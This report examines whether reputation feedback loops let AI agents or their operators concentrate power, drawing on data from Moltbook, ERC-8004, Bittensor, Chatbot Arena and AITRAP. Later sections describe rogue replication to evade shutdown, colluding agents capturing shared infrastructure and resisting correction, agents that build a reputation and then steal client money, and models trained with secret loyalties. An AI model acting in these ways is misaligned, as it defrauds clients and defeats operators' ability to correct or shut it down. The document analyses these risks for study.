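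A shortage of computing power could limit the leader, but it would not necessarily help newcomers. When a truck company in the freight market was full, only its own price rose. If all operators rent computing power from the same provider, however, a shortage raises costs for everyone. The effect would be closer to that in freight if the leader ran its own hardware or the provider limited how much each customer could use.

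A newcomer that needs less computing per job could offer a lower price, but this works only if it can predict its costs. *Marketbench (2026)* tested six language models on 93 software tasks and found that they misjudged both how likely they were to succeed and how much text they would process, which largely determines the computing cost. Auctions based on the models' own estimates assigned the tasks differently from how auctions with accurate information would have.

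A leader that charges too much can lose jobs to newcomers. Under AI-Work's scoring rule, a leader with a reputation of 0.9 can charge up to 2.4 times as much as a newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 before it loses the job. If both have costs of $1, the leader can charge up to $2.40, and the newcomer would have to charge less than its costs to win. In this case, competition limits the leader's profit on each job but not its share of the work.

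The newcomer could accept a loss to build a record. Suppose the leader charges $1.05, barely above cost. At the forgetting rate used in AI-Work's concentration tests, a newcomer that does every job perfectly would need about six jobs to reach a reputation of 0.9. It would lose 57 cents on the first job and about 86 cents in total (an original calculation). A better agent could therefore displace the leader quite cheaply, even if the leader had unlimited capacity and all of the work.

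Entry is this cheap because the score is an average that soon gives little weight to old results. If the platform counted total successes, or if clients distrusted agents with few reviews, a newcomer might have to sell thousands of jobs at a loss. The ability to copy agents therefore makes a large market share more likely, but the type of score has more influence on whether the leader can keep it.

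### Limiting how much one agent can do

Copying an agent removes the limit on how many jobs it can do at once, but a platform could impose one, for example by allowing each operator only 100 jobs at a time. AI-Work's capacity tests suggest that this would reduce concentration, especially where the jobs are similar. However, some clients would get a worse agent.

As with a cap on points, the limit would have to apply to operators rather than accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) introduced simulated markets for testing whether AI agents keep a market stable and honest. The software vendor Swarms describes one of these markets, for used cars, in which a dishonest seller runs several identities. When one identity's reputation falls too low, the seller replaces it with a new one that starts with the default reputation.

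Chiu and colleagues suggest giving agents with lower reputations a better chance of being matched with jobs, but they did not test this. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes a market in which agents post jobs, bid, negotiate and earn reputations. According to Ezaki and colleagues, the paper shows that well-meant interventions can make such a market work worse, so there is reason to try rules like Chiu and colleagues' in a simulation first.

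### Scores with a ceiling

Changing how reputation adds up could also keep a leader from becoming unbeatable. Wicks modelled a market for arbitration in which AI agents weigh quality, cost and reputation to choose a provider to settle their disputes. When reputation was a total that could grow without limit, one provider gained a lasting monopoly. When Wicks used a saturating score, which rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling, several providers continued to compete and better ones could still stand out.

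For example, suppose clients score each provider by adding its reputation to a measure of its quality minus its cost. Provider A has 100 past successes and provider B has 10, but B's quality minus cost is 0.2 higher. If reputation is the number of past successes, A's 90-point lead in reputation makes B's advantage irrelevant.

If reputation is instead R / (R + 10), where R is the number of successes, the score can never exceed 1. A has 0.91 and B has 0.50, so A still wins, but its lead can't keep growing. If B reaches 40 successes while A reaches 1,000, their scores are 0.80 and 0.99. The gap narrows from 0.41 to 0.19, and clients prefer B.

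B can reach 40 successes only if someone hires it while A still ranks first, so a saturating score works best when lower-ranked providers also get some trial jobs.

A ceiling on reputation does not prevent concentration if only one agent can reach it. *Reputation and Pricing Dynamics in Online Markets (2021)* models a seller's reputation as its share of all completed sales, weighting some sellers' sales more than others'. This score cannot exceed 1 either. But if a market has two sellers whose sales count equally, and they have made 90 and 10 sales, their reputations are 0.90 and 0.10, and one can rise only if the other falls.

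The paper proves that once the best-reputed seller attracts every buyer, its reputation approaches 1 and its rivals' reputations approach 0. In this model, the seller's monopoly price does not drive buyers back to its rivals. Under the saturating score, by contrast, A and B can both get close to 1, and the remaining difference between them depends mostly on quality and cost.

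## What has been measured on deployed AI agent platforms

Researchers studying deployed platforms have to rely on what the operators publish, which is mostly votes, ratings and account names. Unlike the designer of a simulated market, they don't know how able each agent is or which jobs it failed to get. The feedback loop exists only if a high score brings an agent resources and those resources raise its score again. It also matters who controls the accounts.

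Researchers have measured five systems closely enough to look for concentration of power. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, and ERC-8004, a public registry of agents, a good score brings attention at most. On Bittensor, Chatbot Arena and AITRAP, a good score can bring tokens, user data or credits.

### Upvotes on Moltbook

Price and colleagues measured an upvote Gini of 0.992 in Moltbook's first twelve days. Removing the 16 accounts with the most upvotes lowers it to 0.837, and removing the top 151 lowers it to 0.786. A few outliers therefore explain much of the inequality, but upvotes are still very unequally distributed without them.

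Later data cast some doubt on the most extreme figures. Price and colleagues' averages imply more than 4 million upvotes in those twelve days (this report's calculation), and one post had 886,840. *Form Without Function* covers the same days and another month but counts only 3.2 million upvotes on posts, and no post has more than 7,858. Moltbook may have removed many votes before the later crawl, or that crawl may have recorded some posts before most of their votes arrived. Upvotes were strongly concentrated in both datasets, but the top 1% of accounts received 97% of them in the first and 43.5% in the second.

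Replies were more evenly spread than upvotes were in either dataset. In a snapshot from 2 February, the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions (Hou and Ji, 2026, *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*).

The advantage of arriving early is hard to interpret. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the time of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes and the latest 1.9, but the medians were much closer, at 21 and 1. They did not correct for time on the site, which could explain a good part of the gap in medians, since at a constant rate an account from the first day would have about twelve times as many upvotes as one from the last day. The gap in averages depends heavily on accounts with enormous totals, and the later data contain no posts with vote counts that large. Price and colleagues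 add that early accounts may have had help from the platform, more skilled operators or less competition.

Activity was also far more concentrated among Moltbook agents than among Reddit users. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same topics over two weeks. The Gini coefficient for posts and comments was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments, almost 20 times as many as the busiest person. A program can keep posting as long as its operator pays, so some of this difference can be explained without a feedback loop.

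### What karma does and where it comes from

Agents with high karma on Moltbook tend to get more attention. *Form Without Function* found that an agent's karma was a better predictor of whether its post would get a response than its follower count or the post's length. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma got a response 95.8% of the time. Part of this link may be circular, because upvotes on a post also add to its author's karma. A cleaner test would use only the karma an agent had before it posted.

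A post's upvotes barely correlated with its word count (0.06) or with whether it contained a link (0.02), though these measures are too crude to show that voters ignored quality. Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.32). *Form Without Function* attributes this to early upvotes moving a post up the feed, where more agents see it and respond.

That explanation fits the way agents use the site. Every 30 minutes, many of them fetch a checklist from Moltbook that tells them to look at the feed and perhaps comment. Just over half of the posts that got any comments got their first within a minute. An agent that responds to whatever is at the top of the feed will favour leaders even if it has no opinion of them.

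The largest karma totals do not seem to come from taking part. The leading account had about 235,000 karma but only four posts. Four posts as popular as the most upvoted one in the data would have received only about 31,000 upvotes in total. *Form Without Function* concludes that this karma came from outside normal participation. The totals may instead have still included votes that had disappeared from the posts.

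The platform also gives agents no money or computing power for karma, so karma gives them nothing to reinvest. Few agents stayed active long enough to build on an early lead. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the 40-day crawl.

It is often unclear whether an account represents an agent. Goyal and colleagues cite work finding that only a minority of active Moltbook agents are autonomous, and Hou and Ji point out that people write the agents' prompts and goals. An account may therefore be popular because its operator is good at getting attention.

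### ERC-8004, a public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain, so that a client can look up an agent it has never dealt with. Anyone can leave feedback on a listed agent except its registered owner or operator. Xiong and colleagues studied the registry on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

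| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Gini of ownership | 0.733 | 0.133 | 0.708 |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

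Most registrations are placeholders. Only 3% to 15% declare a service, and the share of working agents may be lower still because some declared services may not respond.

The ownership figures are weak evidence of who runs the agents. On Base, an account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses, so a large holder at registration may operate few agents. On BSC, ownership looks even, but 85.2% of the agents with usable descriptions use one of two template texts. A few operators may have used many wallets, or many customers may have used the same service.

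Ownership was also concentrated before reputation could have had any effect. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 registrations, which took less than eight hours on launch day. These agents belonged to 394 wallets, and the top ten wallets held 51.4% of them. Operators had registered many of the agents in batches. A high Gini coefficient on a new platform can therefore result simply from some operators automating their registrations.

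### Buying a reputation for less than a cent

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and it sets almost no limit on the values that a reviewer can enter. To move an agent's average from m to a target τ when it already has n ratings, an attacker needs one new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to 0. A limit of 100 on each rating would stop this attack, but a single perfect rating would still lift the median agent above 90.

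Faking ratings is very cheap at the costs in the table. Xiong and colleagues estimate that the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a fake rating there.

Reviewers were flagged as Sybils and grouped together if their accounts' first funds traced back to the same wallet. This method could link strangers, such as customers who withdrew money from the same exchange, so a shared source does not prove fraud. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with identical labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

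Among agents that kept some feedback after the reviews flagged as fake were removed, those reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BSC. Liu found concentration among reviewers too, with one account having written 645 of the 980 feedback records for the first 10,000 agents.

Researchers cannot yet use these scores to test the loop, because hardly any are tied to a job. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records, depending on the chain, contained no proof of a payment or a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there normally receive. There is also no record of clients choosing agents by these scores, and Xiong and colleagues did not try to measure whether manipulation changed anyone's income. A useful test would match each payment to a specific agent, client and rating, and check whether better-rated agents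 got more work afterwards. Payments are currently hard to match to specific agents because several agents can share a wallet.

### How Bittensor turns ratings into pay

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own token, TAO. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for one service such as translation or data storage. Miners supply the service and validators rate it, and these ratings directly determine pay. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the rules that applied until February 2025, under which miners as a group received 41% of the new tokens in each subnet, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%.

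A validator's ratings count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. Suppose three validators rate two miners as follows.

| Validator | Share of stake | Rating of miner X | Rating of miner Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For each miner, the network caps ratings at the highest value that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. The cap for X is 0.5, since A's 45% of the stake is not enough to support its rating of 0.9. The network then adds up the capped ratings, weighted by stake. X ends up with 0.48 and Y with 0.32, so X gets 60% of the miners' tokens. Without the cap, A's high rating would have given X 66%.

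The ceiling limits only those who hold a minority of the stake. If A had 55% of the stake and B only 25%, A's rating of 0.9 for X would stand, and A's rating of 0.1 for Y would cap everyone else's rating of Y. X would then get 87.5% of the tokens, even though B and C had not changed their ratings.

Validators earn more if they have more stake and if they rated the successful miners highly. When all validators give the same ratings, each one's reward is proportional to its stake. If they stake their rewards, they enter the proof-of-stake loop with a feedback exponent of 1.

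So both links in the loop exist for validators, at least in theory. Miners earn tokens from ratings, but the formula for a miner's reward does not include its own stake. A miner could still spend its earnings on better hardware, or become a validator elsewhere. Lui and Sun's counts imply that about 23,000 of some 122,000 wallets had acted as both miner and validator (an original calculation), so moving between the roles is fairly common.

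### Stake, pay and quality on Bittensor

Lui and Sun analysed daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake, and the ceiling gives no protection once a group holds a majority.

Rewards were much more equal among miners, who supplied the AI services, than among validators, who rated them. The average Gini coefficient of rewards was 0.53 for miners and 0.98 for validators.

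Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. The correlation between a subnet's age and its Herfindahl index was −0.59, and the index levelled off at about 0.08 after six months, the value it would have with roughly 12 equal holders. These figures show no sign of subnets moving towards monopoly, but they compare different subnets at different ages, and the older ones may have had more participants from the start.

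Lui and Sun also argue that Bittensor rewards stake far more than quality. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets, about what the rules would produce. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.80 with stake but only 0.10 to 0.30 with "trust", the paper's measure of quality.

Miners' own stake does not enter the formula, so the correlation found for them may arise because successful miners leave their earnings staked. "Trust" is also a weak measure of quality, because it comes from the validators and mostly reflects how much they agree with each other. Results on hidden test tasks would be better evidence.

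As a remedy, Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake counted for each wallet at that of the 88th-percentile wallet. In past data, this cap would have raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. The calculation assumes that large holders would not react, although they could avoid the cap by splitting their stake among more wallets.

The owners of the stake are also hard to identify. A validator's total can include tokens from many backers who share its rewards, and one owner may back several accounts.

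All of these figures predate a change in Bittensor's rules. Until 13 February 2025, the 64 largest validators also determined how Bittensor divided new tokens among the subnets. That day, the Dynamic TAO upgrade replaced their decision with a valuation based on how much people stake in each subnet. Lui and Sun excluded data from after the upgrade so that the same rules applied throughout their sample. They expect the upgrade to affect concentration substantially, but they did not measure its effect.

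### Chatbot Arena: who gets shown and who gets the data

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also applies the site's rules for selecting models to an agent mode.

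This score is based on averages, so appearing in more votes does not in itself raise it. But each appearance helps the model's developer by providing a real user request and often a judgement of the answer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found large differences in who gets these appearances. Using records of 2 million votes, they estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the small developer Reka.

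LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer it. This is an openly stated policy of reputation-weighted allocation, but it is only one cause of the differences in how much data companies get. Large companies also submit more models, and companies that run their own models see every request sent to them, while others may get only a fifth of the data.

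It is less certain whether the data raise the score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on mixtures with different proportions of Arena data. As the proportion rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

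Singh and colleagues partly answer this by noting that ArenaHard scores and Arena scores have a correlation of 98.6%. But that correlation is across different models, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically for Arena's style of question. Entering both versions in the live Arena would test this directly. Even so, the experiment is some of the best evidence from a deployed system that the benefits of a high score can help a developer earn a higher one.

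### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

One of the two ways to gain from this is luck, because among many equally good versions, some will get a few more favourable votes than they deserve. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena stresses that this difference is well within the margins of error of about 20 points. But if those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average (this report's calculation). LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and this gain disappears as new votes come in.

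The other gain lasts because some versions really do please Arena's users more, and a developer who can test 27 of them is more likely to find one. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, though their margins of error overlap slightly. LMArena thinks this selection benefits everyone because it leads to better models. It still favors companies that can afford to build many versions, and they collect more data with each extra version.

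Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena depends on the leaderboard's reputation. Part of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena counted 40.9% of the activity as belonging to open models and complained that an estimate of 8.8% left out most of them. The published paper attributes 8.9% to fully open-source models and 29.7% to other models with downloadable weights, a total of 38.6%.

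Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of the criticisms. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, and it now keeps a public list of retired ones. It also labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. But developers can still test many versions without publishing the results, and the site still sends them the conversations from those tests.

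The policy allows extra appearances for new models as well as for leading ones, which should help with the cold start problem. Arena also reweights the votes so that a model's number of appearances does not distort its score.

First place on Arena has sometimes changed hands quickly, as in November 2024, when it went from Google to OpenAI and back within a week. A single model can lose its lead easily, but the same few companies kept taking first place, so concentration by company is more informative for Arena than concentration by model.

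### AITRAP before and after a change of rules

AITRAP, a much smaller system, opened in October 2026. Its 22 seats each run a different language model, and the agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, followed it for nine days.

On 19 October, the four most active seats had 97.2% of the platform's total activity score. By 25 October, after two sets of rule changes, the top four had 49.4%. The top ten still had 92% to 93% in every later snapshot for which Lei and Lei give a figure. They give none for 19 October, but the top ten's share must have been at least 97.2% then, because the top ten include the top four.

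The share held by the seats ranked fifth to tenth therefore rose from at most 2.8% of the total to about 43%, while the remaining 12 seats together held only 7% or 8%.

The rule changes may not have caused the leaders' decline. The first set, on 19 October, replaced a tax on daily earnings that had reached 98% with one that stopped at 75%. This helped high earners, so it is unlikely to explain the decline. The second set, two days later, raised the rewards for some less common kinds of contribution. It also changed the program that chose some of the agents' actions, which had always prioritized extending an existing chain. Lei and Lei say they cannot separate these effects.

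The platform was also only days old on 19 October, and shares in the urn model move most at the start, so the other seats might have caught up without any new rules.

Outsiders cannot check the two top-four figures because neither snapshot is in the public archive. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform and added test entries through a seat whose name matches that of one of the two highest scorers. Lei and Lei disclose both roles and excluded the test entries from the concentration figures. They also report that if some seats belong together, the top-four share after the changes was 56.7%.

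On AITRAP, activity spread out after the rules changed. But the activity score brings credits only indirectly, and the shares above do not show how the credits were divided. Lei and Lei also do not test the second half of the loop, in which an agent uses credits to produce better work.

A platform's published rules can be a poor guide to the rewards it gives. AITRAP announced a tenfold reward for continuing deep chains of reasoning. In the largest problem, Lei and Lei examined 354 contributions that met the four conditions they had found in the code, and only 36 had received the bonus. The bonus usually depended on whether another agent later built on the contribution, which the announcement had not mentioned. An estimate of AITRAP's feedback exponent from its announcements would therefore be based on a rule that the platform did not apply.

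## From a large share to power: the arguments

Measurements of deployed platforms show who holds the upvotes, stake or votes, but rarely whether the holders can use them to control anyone else. The argument that a large share could eventually bring such control has five steps:

1. A good reputation brings an agent income, or access to jobs and data.
2. The income buys computing power.
3. More computing power improves the agent's work.
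4. Better work raises its reputation, and the loop starts again.
5. At some size, the agent or whoever controls it can shape the rules, or has become too hard to replace.

The first step comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They expect agents with a record of useful work to charge more and to be in greater demand. They also describe a loop that benefits people and companies rather than agents, in which those with more money can afford better agents, which then earn them more money.

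*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a version of this loop in which the agents themselves earn the money and buy the computing power. The report credits the idea to Tomašev and colleagues, but the change is important because humans keep the wealth in the original version. The report also adds the fifth step, which it calls substrate capture.

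### When the loop grows and when it fades

The loop can fade even if the first four steps are all true. Suppose two agents are equally good, but one happens to earn 10% more in one round. Its operator rents 10% more computing power, which improves the agent's work, and so its reputation, by 0.5%. With a feedback exponent of 2, the agent's lead in earnings shrinks to 1% in the next round. With an exponent of 33, about the level in the AI-Work simulation, the lead grows to about 18%.

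In general, a small lead grows if

e × γ > 1

where γ is the feedback exponent and e is the percentage by which reputation rises when the operator spends 1% more (an original calculation, which assumes that operators spend in proportion to income). In the example e is 0.05, a number chosen only for illustration.

The value of e must differ a lot between tasks. Tomašev and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex problems may need more computation while the agent is working. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies often reserve better reasoning or faster answers for customers who pay more, but also expect diminishing returns on many tasks, so cheap agents may become good enough. Once a translation has no errors left to fix, for example, more computing power can't improve it, so a rich operator has no advantage.

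Sharp and colleagues describe a second loop, in which a large company can use its private data to build better agents, which attract more users and so produce more data. Chatbot Arena is a partial example, because leading models appear in more votes there and their developers collect more user requests.

### What a weaker agent costs its user

In negotiation, a better agent can take money directly from a worse one. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had language models bargain over electronic devices, vehicles and property. The study used real retail prices for 100 products and GPT-4o's estimates of what each one cost the seller. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller's agent was given the cost, and only the buyer's agent was given the buyer's budget. The agents could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

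Zhu and colleagues estimated how much users lose when their agent is weak by treating DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and comparing 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The table shows most of the pairings.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
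| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Sellers with a weak agent received prices about 9.5% lower on average, and their loss of profit is larger in percentage terms. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the usual selling price, a 9.5% lower price cuts the profit by nearly half.

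The percentages are less general than they look. The average price was about $1.4 million, so the averages must mostly reflect property deals. The comparison also excludes every case in which at least one pairing failed to agree, and all the models are now old.

Larger versions of Qwen2.5 got better prices than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers. Larger models take more computing power to run, so this result supports the third step of the argument. But the strongest bargainer overall, OpenAI's o3, did not earn the most total profit, and it closed relatively few deals as a seller. GPT-4.1 earned the most, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

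One result goes against the loop. Agents with larger budgets obtained smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points. Some of the agents with larger budgets revealed their budget early and then paid more than the retail price. Part of the gap may exist because a buyer with a small budget can only accept a low price, but the larger budgets still did not make these agents better buyers.

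Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to negotiate far more often than people do, which could make small disadvantages add up. How fast they add up depends on what the agent is doing. A household that overpays by 2% on every purchase loses 2% of its spending however many it makes, but a trader that loses 2% of its capital on every trade has lost about half of it after 34 trades.

The experiment tests whether agents with better models make more money, but not whether that money helps them improve further, because no agent could spend its profits on a stronger model.

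### Do agents keep what they earn?

The second step is harder to support if the agent itself is supposed to own the money. Reid and colleagues list several new payment products for agents, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets a cardholder authorise an agent to complete purchases. The agent spends the cardholder's money, and the arrangement doesn't let it build up its own.

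The studies of Moltbook, ERC-8004, Chatbot Arena and AITRAP don't document an agent that saved its earnings and used them to buy itself a better model. Bittensor comes closer, because validators can stake their rewards and so earn more in later rounds, but people and companies own that stake.

The loop doesn't require the agent to own anything, though. If the operator collects the income and spends it on compute for the agent, the agent's lead can grow just as quickly, but the operator may be the one who gains power. To find out who holds the power, researchers could trace where an agent's income goes and check who can veto the spending.

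### Substrate capture and reputation capture

Reid and colleagues use "substrate" to mean the shared environment that agents work in, including marketplaces, tool directories and reputation systems. Substrate capture occurs when a few agents gain so much influence over this environment that they can reinforce their own position and resist correction. For instance, a group of colluding agents might fill a tool directory with their own tools, or set conventions that favour them and that every newcomer has to follow.

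Reputation capture is a special case in which agents in good standing attract more interactions, and the resulting ratings entrench their position whatever the quality of their work. This account fits volume-based scores well. With an average-based score, capture would have to come from clients who trust long records or from agents that manipulate their ratings.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale, but there are signs that agents are starting to build it. In AI Village, a long-running experiment by the organisation Sage, agents created a public contact page for other agents and registered themselves in agent directories. Reid and colleagues also cite work by the UK AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year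 later. These examples show that agents write infrastructure, but not that a few of them control it.

The fifth step is easiest to defend where the rules themselves give control to holders of a large share, as they do for majority stakeholders on Bittensor. On a marketplace that uses scores only to assign jobs, the argument needs another source of control, such as clients who can't easily switch.

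### Taxes, ceilings and resets

Reid and colleagues propose four ways to correct capture: taxation, ceilings, reallocation and resetting the infrastructure. They do not test these remedies, but the urn model gives some idea of how each would work.

A flat tax alone would change little, because it takes the same percentage from everyone and leaves the ratio between any two agents' incomes unchanged. If the platform shares the proceeds equally, the result is the same as a guaranteed minimum share. Resetting all scores removes the current leader, but if the exponent is above 1, the same rule will eventually produce another. A reset works best together with a change to the rule.

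Ceilings fail if one party can open many accounts. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, or about 88 agents each on average. They suggest tying each agent to a verified person, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person.

These remedies also need someone to apply them. A platform can adjust a score it calculates itself. It is much harder to correct prices, or to act at all on an open network where no one has authority over all the participants. Reid and colleagues note that no one on such a network can see the whole population either, so a dangerous concentration could go unnoticed.

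Tomašev and colleagues suggest equalising budgets instead of scores. Each user would get the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid for computing power, data or priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody would prefer another person's bundle of resources to their own. A more capable agent could still bid more cleverly or get more out of what it wins. If the platform hands out equal budgets only once, early winners may also carry their advantage into later auctions, though Tomašev and colleagues mention refreshing the credits periodically, which would limit this.

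### Who can switch the agent off

A common objection to the whole argument is that operators can take away anything their agents hold. The operator controls the agent's account and can usually put a different model behind it without losing the account's reputation.

On this view, the power belongs to people and organisations. Sharp and colleagues treat agents as delegates, and see the inequality in who has access to agents, how good those agents are, and how many each person or company can run. They also point to gatekeepers such as cloud providers, financial institutions and large software platforms, which can decide which agents get to use their systems, so even a very successful operator may depend on them.

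But a company with the legal right to switch an agent off may not be able to afford to do so. Suppose it gets 90% of its income from one agent, and no other model does the job as well. Its managers might keep the agent running despite serious doubts about its behaviour. The agent could constrain their decisions in this way without owning anything or even seeking influence.

Operators could also lose control entirely. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown. Whether an agent can hold money would matter a great deal here, because one that pays for its own servers no longer depends on its operator. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting spending and the number of copies, and using less capable models where possible. They say this risk is at the edge of what organisations deploying agents can address.

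### Can people with AI advisers keep up?

Even if AI agents became excellent investors, people might not fall behind them. Someone with an AI adviser could buy the same assets and earn the same return. Some of the best investments are closed to ordinary investors, but such restrictions probably apply at least as strongly to AIs. People with privileged access and good AI advice would then probably gain at the expense of everyone else.

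*If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, extends this to a scenario in which everyone asks the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. Agents that get lucky early grow fastest, and eventually one conglomerate owns nearly everything worth owning. Ordinary companies become harder to manage as they grow, but the post assumes agents avoid this problem by copying themselves. Human shareholders still own the conglomerate, though very unequally.

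The scenario depends on larger investors continuing to earn higher returns. If some investors got lucky in the first year but everyone earned the same percentage after that, their shares would stop changing. A comment on the post adds that a sufficiently large owner could turn wealth into power by influencing laws, charging monopoly prices or using force.

### Building trust and then betraying it

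A valuable reputation gives an operator a reason to behave well, but it also attracts money that a dishonest agent could take. Gatta and colleagues compare these two effects in a model of an agent that handles other people's money for a fee. At any time, it can take part of that money and restart under a new identity. They call the gain from cheating, compared with staying honest, the agent's temptation. If there is no deposit to lose and reputation changes very slowly, temptation rises with reputation when

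θ > f / (1 − β)

Here θ is the fraction of the money the agent can steal, f is the fee per dollar, and β is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. The right-hand side is today's value of earning the fee on one dollar every period, forever.

With a fee of 6 cents per dollar and β = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.60. If the agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar, every extra dollar of business adds 70 cents to the gain from cheating but only 60 cents to the value of staying honest. With β = 0.95, it would add $1.20 to the value of staying honest. The agent can't steal more than the whole dollar, so a better reputation would then always reduce the temptation to cheat. An operator who expects to leave the market soon has a lower β because they care less about future income.

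Even when the temptation to cheat rises, whether cheating pays also depends on the cost of starting again and the income the agent would earn under its new identity. Suppose starting again costs $50, and a new account handles only $10 per period. With the 6-cent fee and β = 0.9, cheating pays only for an agent that handles more than about $446 per period. If starting again costs $10, the threshold falls to $46, so cheaper new identities make cheating worthwhile for much smaller agents (both thresholds are original calculations from the paper's formula).

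A deposit can remove the temptation to cheat. In this example, if the agent has to stake 20% of the money it handles, and tying up the stake costs it 3% of that stake per period, cheating no longer pays at any size. However, rich operators can afford a deposit more easily. Gatta and colleagues also find that, in their model, a larger deposit can lead honest agents to put less effort into their work.

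The punishment also has to last. An agent that keeps the same account after cheating can keep much of its business too if its score changes slowly. Gatta and colleagues find that cheating is then generally optimal in more situations than when a cheat has to start again from almost nothing.

The model is meant for agents whose operators are hard to trace. If a court can make the operator repay the money, cheating is less attractive than in the model. If nobody can trace the operator, a large share can be dangerous even if it gives the agent no say over the rules, because the agent can cheat many clients at once.

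### Many agents, one model

A market with many accounts and operators can still depend on a single model. Reid and colleagues warn that on open networks, no organisation can verify how widely other agents share a model, so this dependence could go unnoticed.

Agents that share a model can still be separate actors, since they may have different instructions and compete for the same clients. Their combined share of resources becomes power if someone can steer all of them, or if they coordinate by themselves.

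The model's developer is the most obvious candidate for steering the agents. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that a developer might train a model with "secret loyalties", so that it appears to serve its users while secretly advancing the interests of a small group. If that model ran most of the leading agents, having separate operators would offer little protection.

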